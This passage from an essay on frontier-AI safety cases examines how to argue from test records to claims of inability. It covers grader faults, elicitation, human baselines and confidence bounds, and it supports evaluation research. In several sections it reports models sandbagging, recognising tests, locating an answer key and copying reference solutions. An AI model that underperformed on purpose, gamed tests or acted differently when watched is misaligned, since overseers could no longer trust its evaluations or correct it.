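Toulmin's model of argument explicitly includes the missing explanation, which it calls the warrant. The landlord's warrant would be that an alarm that sounds when someone presses the button will also sound when it detects smoke.

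Rushby considers Toulmin's influence on safety cases unfortunate. In ordinary logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B are about. This lets reviewers check the reasoning separately from the subject matter, and anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and Rushby objects that Toulmin gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter.

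Assurance 2.0 turns the warrant into a side claim, which works like any other premise. If W is the side claim, S the lower claim and C the higher one, "W implies that S implies C" is logically the same as "W and S together imply C". So the side claim needs its own support and can have its own defeaters. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes the international standard for assurance cases as keeping the reasoning more distinct from the premises. Under the standard, confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on a separate justification for the inference.

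Rushby's criticism is strongest for the upper part of a safety case, where claims support other claims. Toulmin's approach fits the bottom part fairly well, because specialists disagree about what an AI test result shows, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that logic cannot assess the step from a record to a claim.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues took a different approach for GSN in 2011. Their "assured safety argument", which Rushby covers in his survey, separates the reasons the system is safe (the safety argument) from the reasons for trusting that argument's evidence and inferences (the confidence argument). Markers called assurance claim points connect the two. For example, a marker on the line between a test report and a claim leads to an argument about whether the report is good enough.

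Rushby gives an example of the difference from the DO-178C guidelines for airliner software. One section concerns whether the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the whole system's requirements. Two kinds of objective check this directly: that the software requirements correctly include everything they should, and that they add nothing extra. Another objective is that the requirements are verifiable. Verifiable requirements can still be wrong, but reviewers can check them more reliably, so Rushby suggests treating this objective as a "confidence claim".

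Separating the two arguments keeps the main diagram readable. This works well for questions about record-keeping, which arise for every test, but is riskier for questions of relevance. A reader who skipped the confidence argument would see a stealth score under a claim about sabotage and might not realise that anyone disputes the connection.

### Rebuilding DeepMind's comparison with humans

Node C1.2.1.2 in DeepMind's diagram, the claim that the model performs worse than humans on the proxy tasks, is a good candidate for rebuilding, because the original attaches two sets of results to a single claim. A rebuilt version would begin with a measured claim for each set:

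- **The model's results.** "In 50 attempts at each of five stealth tasks, the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with DeepMind's supporting software, had the following success rates."
- **The human results.** "The following people, with these instructions and this much time, had the following success rates on the same five tasks."

An evidence-incorporation step connects each claim to its records. Its side claims are about provenance: the transcripts come from the stated version of the model, the scoring program marked attempts correctly, and the evaluators left no attempts out. Task files, version logs and a sample of attempts marked by hand could support them. A defeater might be that the scoring program counted crashed attempts as failures.

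The next step is a concretion, which defines "lower performance" across the five tasks. DeepMind might limit the claim to the three tasks where the model's success rates were low. But choosing them after seeing the results would look like cherry-picking unless DeepMind had an independent reason, such as that they most resemble the threats it is worried about. Once the claim is precise, comparing the scores is a calculation.

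This establishes only that one preview version did worse than a particular group of people. To reach the original wording, which is about "Model X" and "humans", DeepMind would need a substitution with several side claims:

| Side claim | Evidence that could support it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the people faced comparable conditions. | Instructions, time limits and tools for both | The people struggled with an interface that the model did not have to use. |
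| The gap is too large to be due to chance. | The score for every attempt, by the model and by each person | The human results are few and vary widely. |
| The people represent the humans in the claim. | Recruitment records and details of their experience | The volunteers were beginners, or did not try hard. |
| The model's scores are close to the best it can do. | Results with different prompts and supporting software, and checks for sandbagging | The model recognised the test and held back. |
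| The released version performs like the preview. | A rerun of some of the tasks on the released version | Later training improved the model's planning. |

DeepMind itself cautioned that the human baselines are noisy and that the results may understate what the model can do. The reviewers attached both doubts to this node, and the one about the baselines clearly belongs here.

The doubt about understated results may also belong in the table, depending on what the node means. If "has lower performance" is read literally, it would be true of a model that failed on purpose, since that model did perform worse. Sandbagging would then undermine only the later inference that the model lacks the ability, so the side claim about the model's best performance belongs one step higher, where the argument moves from low scores to a lack of stealth. If "performance" means what the model can achieve when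 it tries, the side claim belongs in the table. Either arrangement works, but the original wording allows both readings, so an author could easily leave the side claim out of both places.

### Where the evidence stops

The rebuilt node is much longer than the original, and each entry in the table can itself be questioned. Recruitment records can support a claim about the volunteers, but someone might ask why we should trust them. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a method called CASCADE adds a claim about confidence wherever evidence supports a claim, and the confidence claim must have evidence too. Bloomfield and colleagues warn on their diagram that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", and no safety case could be finished if every item needed another item to support it.

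They suggest arguing for trustworthiness once for the whole case where the same arguments apply throughout. If DeepMind used the same logging system for all sixteen of its evaluations, it could argue once that the logs are accurate and refer to that argument for each evaluation. This shortens the case but does not answer the objection, because the shared claim still needs evidence. A fault in the logging system would also affect every result, so the shared claim deserves more scrutiny than it would if it supported only one.

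Another option is to move whole topics out of the argument and into what Bloomfield and Rushby call external theories. In an example they borrow from Michael Holloway, a teenager named Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game. Holloway's argument that Tim is a safe driver has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Jon's father might reasonably ask whether these are the right four things to check. A full answer would need accident statistics and research on young drivers, and would overwhelm the argument.

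Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate "theory of driving safety by young men". The father would then need to establish only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. Reviewers could assess a widely used theory once, and later cases could rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby even say that standards bodies should deliver theories instead of guidelines. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that industrial committees might standardise such theories for AI, including the evidence and side claims that each requires.

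This would help most with methods that many developers share, such as comparing models with people. But DeepMind's case cited no external theories, so its reviewers skipped that part of their assessment. There must also be a reason to trust a theory, such as its record in earlier cases. Because AI models change quickly, a theory that worked for one generation could fail for the next, much as the old validation did not cover the oracle's new requirements.

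Neither approach includes a rule for when to stop, so Bloomfield and Rushby add one. Under their standard, indefeasibility, authors can stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy the system. Some doubts will always remain, but authors must have examined them, judged the risk and recorded their decision.

The rule makes the regress manageable because most doubts about records are too small to matter. Suppose a model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts at a task while people succeeded in 40 of 50, and an audit found that the scoring program gets about one attempt in 50 wrong. Correcting the errors would barely change the gap, so there would be little point in checking the audit itself. But sandbagging could account for the whole gap, so a developer with limited time should look into that first.

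Applying the rule still takes judgement about which doubts are credible, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to stop looking for them early. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want authors to search actively for defeaters and to record both the ones they accept and the ones they reject. The record is particularly useful in Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, which assumes that a reasoning step is justified unless someone attaches a defeater to it. Without a record of rejected defeaters, a step that nobody had examined would look the same as one that had survived a serious challenge.

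## From a test record to a claim about what the model can do on the tasks

A test record shows what a model did, for example that it failed a task 50 times out of 50, but an inability argument needs a claim about what the model *can* do. The first step is to infer from the record what the model can do on the test tasks alone, leaving open whether those tasks represent real-world tasks. DeepMind's evidence is strongest at this step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rates it as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed.

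Even this narrow claim needs at least five side claims:

| Side claim | What may have happened if it is false |
|---|---|
| The tasks are solvable and the grader marks attempts correctly. | The grader failed a correct solution or passed a wrong one. |
| The run used the stated model and settings. | The score belongs to a different system. |
| The answers had not leaked into training, and the model could not look them up. | The model passed by recalling or copying. |
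| The evaluators made enough attempts. | A model that sometimes succeeds scored zero by chance. |
| Elicitation was adequate. | The model could have done the task with more time or better tools, or if it had tried. |

The settings matter because a score depends on both the model and its supporting software, or scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran each of three models on 642 coding tasks with three different scaffolds. GLM-5.3's score varied by about a point. Inkling solved 84.1% of the tasks with one scaffold and 91.6% with another, so a record that gives only the name "Inkling" could fit either figure.

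### Why a failure shows less than a success

If the grader is right and the answers had not leaked, a model's best score so far is a lower bound on what it can do. The model might do better with other tools, another prompt or more time.

An inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's capability instead. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a rigorous test. A test has task validity if a model succeeds at the task exactly when it has the target capability, and outcome validity if the grader passes an attempt exactly when it succeeds. An inability argument uses only one direction of each condition, that a model with the capability would succeed and that the grader would pass its successful attempt.

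When a safety case relies on a model failing a test, faults that lower scores matter much more than faults that raise them. A strict grader or a tight time limit can make a capable model look harmless. If the grader is lenient or an answer has leaked, a model that fails anyway has failed an easier test than the evaluators intended.

### What zero successes can rule out

Even with a perfect grader, a model may fail by chance. The calculation is the same as for the 299 software tests, with failures in place of passes. If the model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

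p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model at the bound succeeds at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

The last column matters when an attacker can keep trying. Even if a model fails ten times in a row, evaluators cannot rule out that it would almost certainly succeed at least once in the next ten attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in ten attempts is no more than about 5%, they would need nearly 600 failures in a row.

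Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 attempts at each of eight situational-awareness evaluations, so DeepMind could rule out success rates above about 5.8% on each. The true rates may well be zero, but a model with a 1% success rate would still have about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A company that ran such a model thousands of times a day would see it succeed often.

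### Why repeated runs are not independent

Those eight evaluations add up to 400 failures, but whatever makes one of the tasks hard affects all 50 attempts at it. It would therefore be a mistake to put n = 400 into the formula, which would give a bound of about 0.7%.

Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on each of ten hacking tasks, and it never succeeds. For any one task, the ten runs may be close to independent, and they give an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate. But the evaluators have sampled only ten hacking tasks of this kind. If the choice of task completely determines the outcome, the other nine runs on each task add no information about the success rate across such tasks, so the upper bound on that rate is also 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent attempts would give.

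Most tests fall somewhere in between. When Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds, differences between tasks explained about 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.32, 100 attempts count as about 26 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 11%. These figures are rough because the correction is designed for averages and the 32% comes from coding tasks that the models mostly solved. Still, the calculation suggests that evaluators with a limited budget should usually add tasks before adding runs.

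The runs also share a prompt, a grader and a token limit (a cap on how much text the model can read and write), so adding more runs can't reveal a problem that affects all of them.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Recent audits have found such problems in many widely used tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a bug in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. Three experts reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

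In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", but its description never gives that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. If a model failed that problem in all 64 runs, the formula would give an upper bound of 4.6%, even though the model might have fixed the fault in every run.

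OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. Their figure is higher partly because it counts every task-specific change, including 15 rewordings that fixed no defect and 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. But some repairs had a large effect. Of the 27 tasks whose instructions they repaired, there were 18 that no model configuration they tried had solved in the original version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. Anyone who had cited the earlier failures as evidence of inability would have been wrong, because the instructions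 were at fault.

Graders also make mistakes with agents that use web browsers and desktop software. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. In 10.7% of the 150 attempts, the agent had done the task but the grader had marked it as a failure. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a machine that had no battery information. Error rates varied from none in 24 attempts on one benchmark to about 22% on two others.

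A developer could not apply the combined 15.3% to its own results. That figure is the share of *recorded failures* that were graded wrongly, and it depends on how capable the agents were, since an agent that never solves anything gives the grader no correct solutions to reject. The zero-success bound should instead be adjusted by the share of *correct solutions* that the grader rejects. If a grader randomly rejects one correct solution in five, a 3% bound on the pass rate becomes a bound of about 3.75% on the success rate (3% ÷ 0.8). If it rejects every correct solution to a task, the pass rate puts no bound on the success rate for that task.

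*Veritas* (2026) audited the graders of six current benchmarks by feeding them solutions whose quality was known:

- In MCP-Atlas, where an AI model does the grading, the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks, and 47 tasks rejected a correct paraphrase.
- In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks either accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.
- In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.
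- In Terminal-Bench 4.0, only 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output.

The DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench faults make grading too lenient, which is a problem for a claim that a model is capable but much less so for an inability argument. The rejected paraphrases are more dangerous to an inability argument because marking correct answers wrong makes a model look less capable than it is.

The simplest check on a task is to submit a solution known to be correct. The reference solution is a poor choice because the people who wrote the hidden tests often had it in front of them, so it would pass even a test like "get_annotation". Dan and colleagues used a better check for their repairs. They had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution work from the new instructions, and they went ahead with the repair only if that engineer's solution passed. A developer could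 do the same for a dangerous-capability test by having a skilled person solve each task without seeing the answer, and cite the results as evidence that the tasks are solvable and the grader accepts correct solutions.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI had one model question three others about problems in SWE-bench Verified, with 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A model can also find answers during the test. In an early round of repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those passes remained after they blocked access to the site.

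Leaked answers inflate scores, so they rarely threaten an inability argument directly. If a model has seen the answers and still fails, it probably can't do the task. But they can weaken the argument indirectly when a developer cites the model's high score on a familiar public test as evidence that its tools and prompts work well. If the model remembers the answers to that test, it could score well even with a poor set-up, and the same set-up might then lower its performance on the new, secret tasks that the safety case depends on.

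### Tools, prompts and token budgets

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes a separate claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. This claim rests on two others, that the evaluators made enough effort and that the model was not sandbagging. The template also includes a side claim that nothing else could cause under-elicitation, but leaves it as an unsupported assumption.

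One way to make too little effort is to stop the model too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger token budgets than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and summarised earlier work when it grew too long. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each condition:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in score (points) |
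|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The spread around the two large averages was nearly as wide as the averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A small gain also doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, since other tools or prompts might still help. The most important result for safety cases about hacking comes from McFadyen and colleagues' reanalysis of a separate set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. A claim of inability based on such a test should state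 the token budget, because nobody knows what the models could do with more.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they did not. That feedback is arguably a form of cheating on an exam question, but it is realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked.

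Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, so a limit that was ample for last year's model may be too low for its successor. But running out of tokens does not show that the limit caused the failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and another did in 19%. Yet both models' performance barely changed when the evaluators simulated different budgets. Evaluators therefore need to plot success against budget, because a curve that has levelled off is much better evidence than a large limit that the budget did not hold the model back.

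How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation where the threat is an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, they ask evaluators to refine prompts, tools and additional training until returns diminish, and to have independent reviewers check the transcripts. They also list possible defeaters, such as other groups keeping their best techniques secret or a government training the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Since evaluators cannot rule these out, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability threshold low enough to leave a margin. This seems sensible, but the size of the margin needs its own justification, and it is hard to choose one figure for every test when gains are as uneven as those McFadyen and colleagues found.

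### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

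These figures measure how well models can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or whether doing so changes their behavior. The test transcripts also included a larger share of short questions and answers, and the real ones a larger share of long coding sessions, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

Models mention the possibility of being tested much less often in their own reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Realistic tasks may help keep the rate down. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks set in Google's own research code and found that models showed low rates of awareness that they were being tested.

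Some evidence links awareness of being tested with better behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested robot-controlling models on hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the tasks that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode the model suspected a test, considered refusing, and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

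A model that recognises a test undermines an inability argument if it responds by holding back. Recognition by itself does no harm, and it can even raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was in BrowseComp, a web-research test, and located the answer key.

### Sandbagging

If a model would deliberately fail a test it could pass, evaluators should expect the same low score whether or not it has the ability, so the score is almost no evidence either way. Extra attempts do not help, because the model could deliberately fail them all. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) lists the absence of strategic underperformance among the assumptions a developer would have to establish, and describes many of these assumptions as open problems.

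Developers have offered several kinds of evidence that their models do not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests. One kind comes from reviewing transcripts. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes using another model to grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. The sample included a "helpful-only" version of the model, which helps because ordinary refusals can otherwise look like inability. In a later report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging.

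When a check finds no deliberate underperformance, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the check catches it when it is there. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it could train the models itself. The first team had built the underperforming models to escape detection, so an ordinary model might be easier to catch. Even so, transcripts that show no sign of underperformance are weak evidence until the developer has shown that its check can catch known examples.

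A different argument is that the model is not good enough at deception to fool its evaluators. In a risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". This argument risks being circular if the evidence for weak deception is a low score on a deception test, because a sandbagging model could also have produced that score. DeepMind's stealth tests have the same problem.

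Comparing a model with earlier ones helps detect sandbagging, and Anthropic cites continuity with past models as evidence against deception that would undermine its evaluations. If abilities have risen steadily from models that were too weak to sandbag, a new model that fell well below the trend would stand out. The comparison works less well if a model holds back just enough to stay on the trend, or if an ability appears suddenly.

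The most promising evidence comes from further training. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in all their sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so it could not reliably identify the ones that were. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the higher score is a better lower bound on what the model can do, whatever caused the increase.

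This result has limits. Both sandbagging models in the main experiment came from the same base model, and sandbagging that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model adopts through its own reasoning. The tasks also had clear correct answers. For a long stealth task, someone would first have to produce a good demonstration, and the model might succeed with a different strategy that the demonstration does not bring out.

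The review of DeepMind's case lists "absence of a proof for lack of sandbagging" among its main findings. That standard is too high, because nobody currently knows how to provide such a proof. A developer could reasonably report the scores before and after this kind of training, show that its transcript checks catch planted examples, and record the remaining doubt as a defeater.

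## What a human baseline must show

Suppose a developer finds that a model solves about 40% of a set of hacking tasks. That figure alone does not show whether the model would be much use to a criminal, because the tasks might be trivial or might defeat most professionals. A human baseline shows how hard the tasks are for people. If trained novices solve 80% of them, the developer can claim that the model is worse at these tasks than a trained novice.

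The hacking template by Goemans and colleagues uses claims of this form. One is that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. An apprentice is one level above the attacker they have in mind, a technical non-expert. If the system can't match an apprentice, the reasoning goes, it can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. (A person and a model might do better together than either would alone, so the template also allows for trials of people working with AI help.)

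A comparison between a model and a human baseline holds only if enough people with the right skills took part and really tried, and if they and the model worked under comparable conditions and were scored by the same rules.

Mistakes on these points are worse for an inability argument when they set the baseline too high, because a capable model then looks harmless. If the baseline is too low, the model looks relatively strong and the developer gets a false alarm. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that poorly motivated participants can make the baseline too low.

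### Which people

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that human baselines can suggest that there is a standard or average human. A safety claim can avoid this by naming the group it compares the AI with, and the right group depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which makes sense for comparing AI with people in general. That sample would be of little use for comparing AI with hackers, since most adults would score close to zero on hacking tasks.

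The term "expert" is also vague. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well people and models predict the results of scientific experiments. About 74% of the people in its baseline had doctorates, but the researchers still matched each person to questions in their own field, so that a chemist's mistakes about biology would not lower the expert score.

Knowing a particular system can matter as much as general skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave outside contractors five real issues from METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Five issues is a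 small sample, but with gaps this large, "as good as a professional" could mean very different things depending on whether the professional already knows the code.

The most skilled employees in DeepMind's argument would also know their company's systems well, an advantage that people from outside would lack.

### Effort, conditions and scoring

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Contractors who worked professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity did the longer tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the models while METR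 recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. Its own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds, in an app that timed them more accurately.

Even with this much care, motivation was a problem. The payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Although METR would pay contractors for up to 8 hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, using the same method as for the models. They considered this figure artificially low.

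Whether a model matches humans can depend heavily on how motivated the humans were. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares Claude Opus 4.5 directly with METR's contractors and concludes that the model has basically caught up with them. But if properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model would match them only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes.

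People and models also need comparable conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools, but identical conditions can be unfair to either side. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so they can get far more done in the same eight hours. People have to learn an unfamiliar interface. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

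McCaslin and colleagues suggest that evaluators should often imitate the conditions of likely attackers instead. This is the better rule for an inability argument. The human participants should have the time and tools that the group in the claim would have, and the model should have whatever its users could give it. The developer should report every difference between the human and model set-ups so that reviewers can judge whether it favours one side.

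People and models should be tested on the same tasks, which rules out many baselines borrowed from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes most of its human scores from published studies. Its images for one visual task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would be likely to beat the published score. A baseline that is too low would make the models look better by comparison. If the new images had been harder, the baseline would have been too high, and a capable model might have seemed to fall short.

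Scoring rules for people and models can differ in less obvious ways. On METR's short fill-in-the-blank tasks, people could keep trying until they got the answer right. That is reasonable for measuring how long people take, but it would inflate the human success rate if the model had only one try. For the repository issues, METR's maintainers graded people and models on the same scale, from 0 for a fix that needed a fundamental redesign to 1 for one they could accept unchanged.

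### How many people

Suppose five people attempt a hacking task and four succeed. The obvious estimate of the human success rate is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the true rate p at which four or more successes out of five would occur only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.28

The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time (1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99).

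A model that succeeds 40% of the time cannot be reliably placed below these people, because 40% is well inside the interval. If people in general also succeeded 40% of the time, at least four out of five would still succeed about 9% of the time. Only the lower end of the interval matters for an inability argument, so a developer could reasonably use a one-sided 95% bound, but that is about 34%, still below the model's 40%.

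A larger sample would help:

| People | Successes | Exact 95% interval | Chance that the interval lies wholly above 40%, if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% | 68% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | over 99% |

The last column is a power calculation, which evaluators can use before recruiting anyone to estimate how likely a study of a given size is to detect a gap. With five people, the study would probably miss the gap even if people's true success rate were twice the model's. The table treats the model's 40% as exact. If it comes from 20 successes in 50 attempts, it has its own confidence interval of about 26% to 55%, and 20 people would be a safer minimum than 10.

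These calculations assume that the people are a random sample of the group in the claim, and a larger sample does not correct a biased one. *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI personas answer in interviews, recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63, when the human scores had stabilised. Adding each new wave did not significantly change the scores of the sample as a whole. But 53 of the final 63 people were also in the previous sample, so a large difference was unlikely. Participants also recruited each other, and the sample leaned towards Koreans, so the scores may have settled on the average for one circle of acquaintances.

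### Who gets counted

Evaluators can also shift a baseline after testing, for example by keeping only the best performers. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline".

If each expert has a 50% chance of succeeding, at least one of two will succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of five 97% of the time. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would then fall below an "expert baseline" based on the best result, even though it outperforms a typical expert. Using the best result makes sense if the claim is about top performers, as DeepMind's was, though the better of two volunteers may still be far from the best in the world. Using it to support a claim that a model is worse than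 an ordinary expert would be misleading.

Leaving out people who give up has a similar effect. Suppose ten people attempt a test, four quit, and the other six average 80%. The baseline is 80% if the evaluators drop the four who quit, but 48% if they count them as zeros. A model that scores 60% is below the first baseline and above the second.

METR faced this choice with times instead of scores. In the larger of its task suites, Kwa and colleagues estimated how long each task takes using only the 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They acknowledged that this makes tasks look shorter and models therefore look less capable, particularly on long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

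Kwa and colleagues left failures out because some people seemed to have quit when they were bored or interrupted, not because the task was too hard. But others probably quit because they were stuck, and evaluators often can't tell the two groups apart. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later adjusted task lengths for human success rates where it had the data. For a safety case, the simplest solution is to report the baseline both with and without failures. If the model falls below both figures, it is below the baseline regardless of why people quit.

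### What reviews of baselines have found

McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found several common weaknesses in human baselines for AI evaluations. Samples are often too small, evaluators sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, and some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans the average covers. The review recommends using power calculations to choose the sample size.

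Many reports omit basic facts about their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test models' understanding of images. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit for participants and only one stated their screen resolution. Readers can't interpret a human score without such details. Few of these benchmarks would appear in a safety case, so the audit is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests.

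The STREAM standard would require a developer to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited and motivated them, and how much time and what resources they had. It would also require a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented baseline of 15 experts who score 62% on average, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%. Even in this example of good reporting, the interval spans 20 points, so a reader could not clearly tell whether a model that scored 55% did better or worse than the experts.

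### Setting a pass threshold

Developers often turn a baseline into a threshold, a score below which they treat the model as lacking the ability. This requires the side claim that a system *with* the ability would score above the threshold. A developer could use a baseline to support that claim as follows:

1. Name the group whose level of ability would be dangerous, and test a sample of that group on the tasks.
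2. Start from the lower end of the human interval, since the group's true success rate might be that low.
3. Subtract a margin for ability that the evaluators may have failed to elicit from the model.
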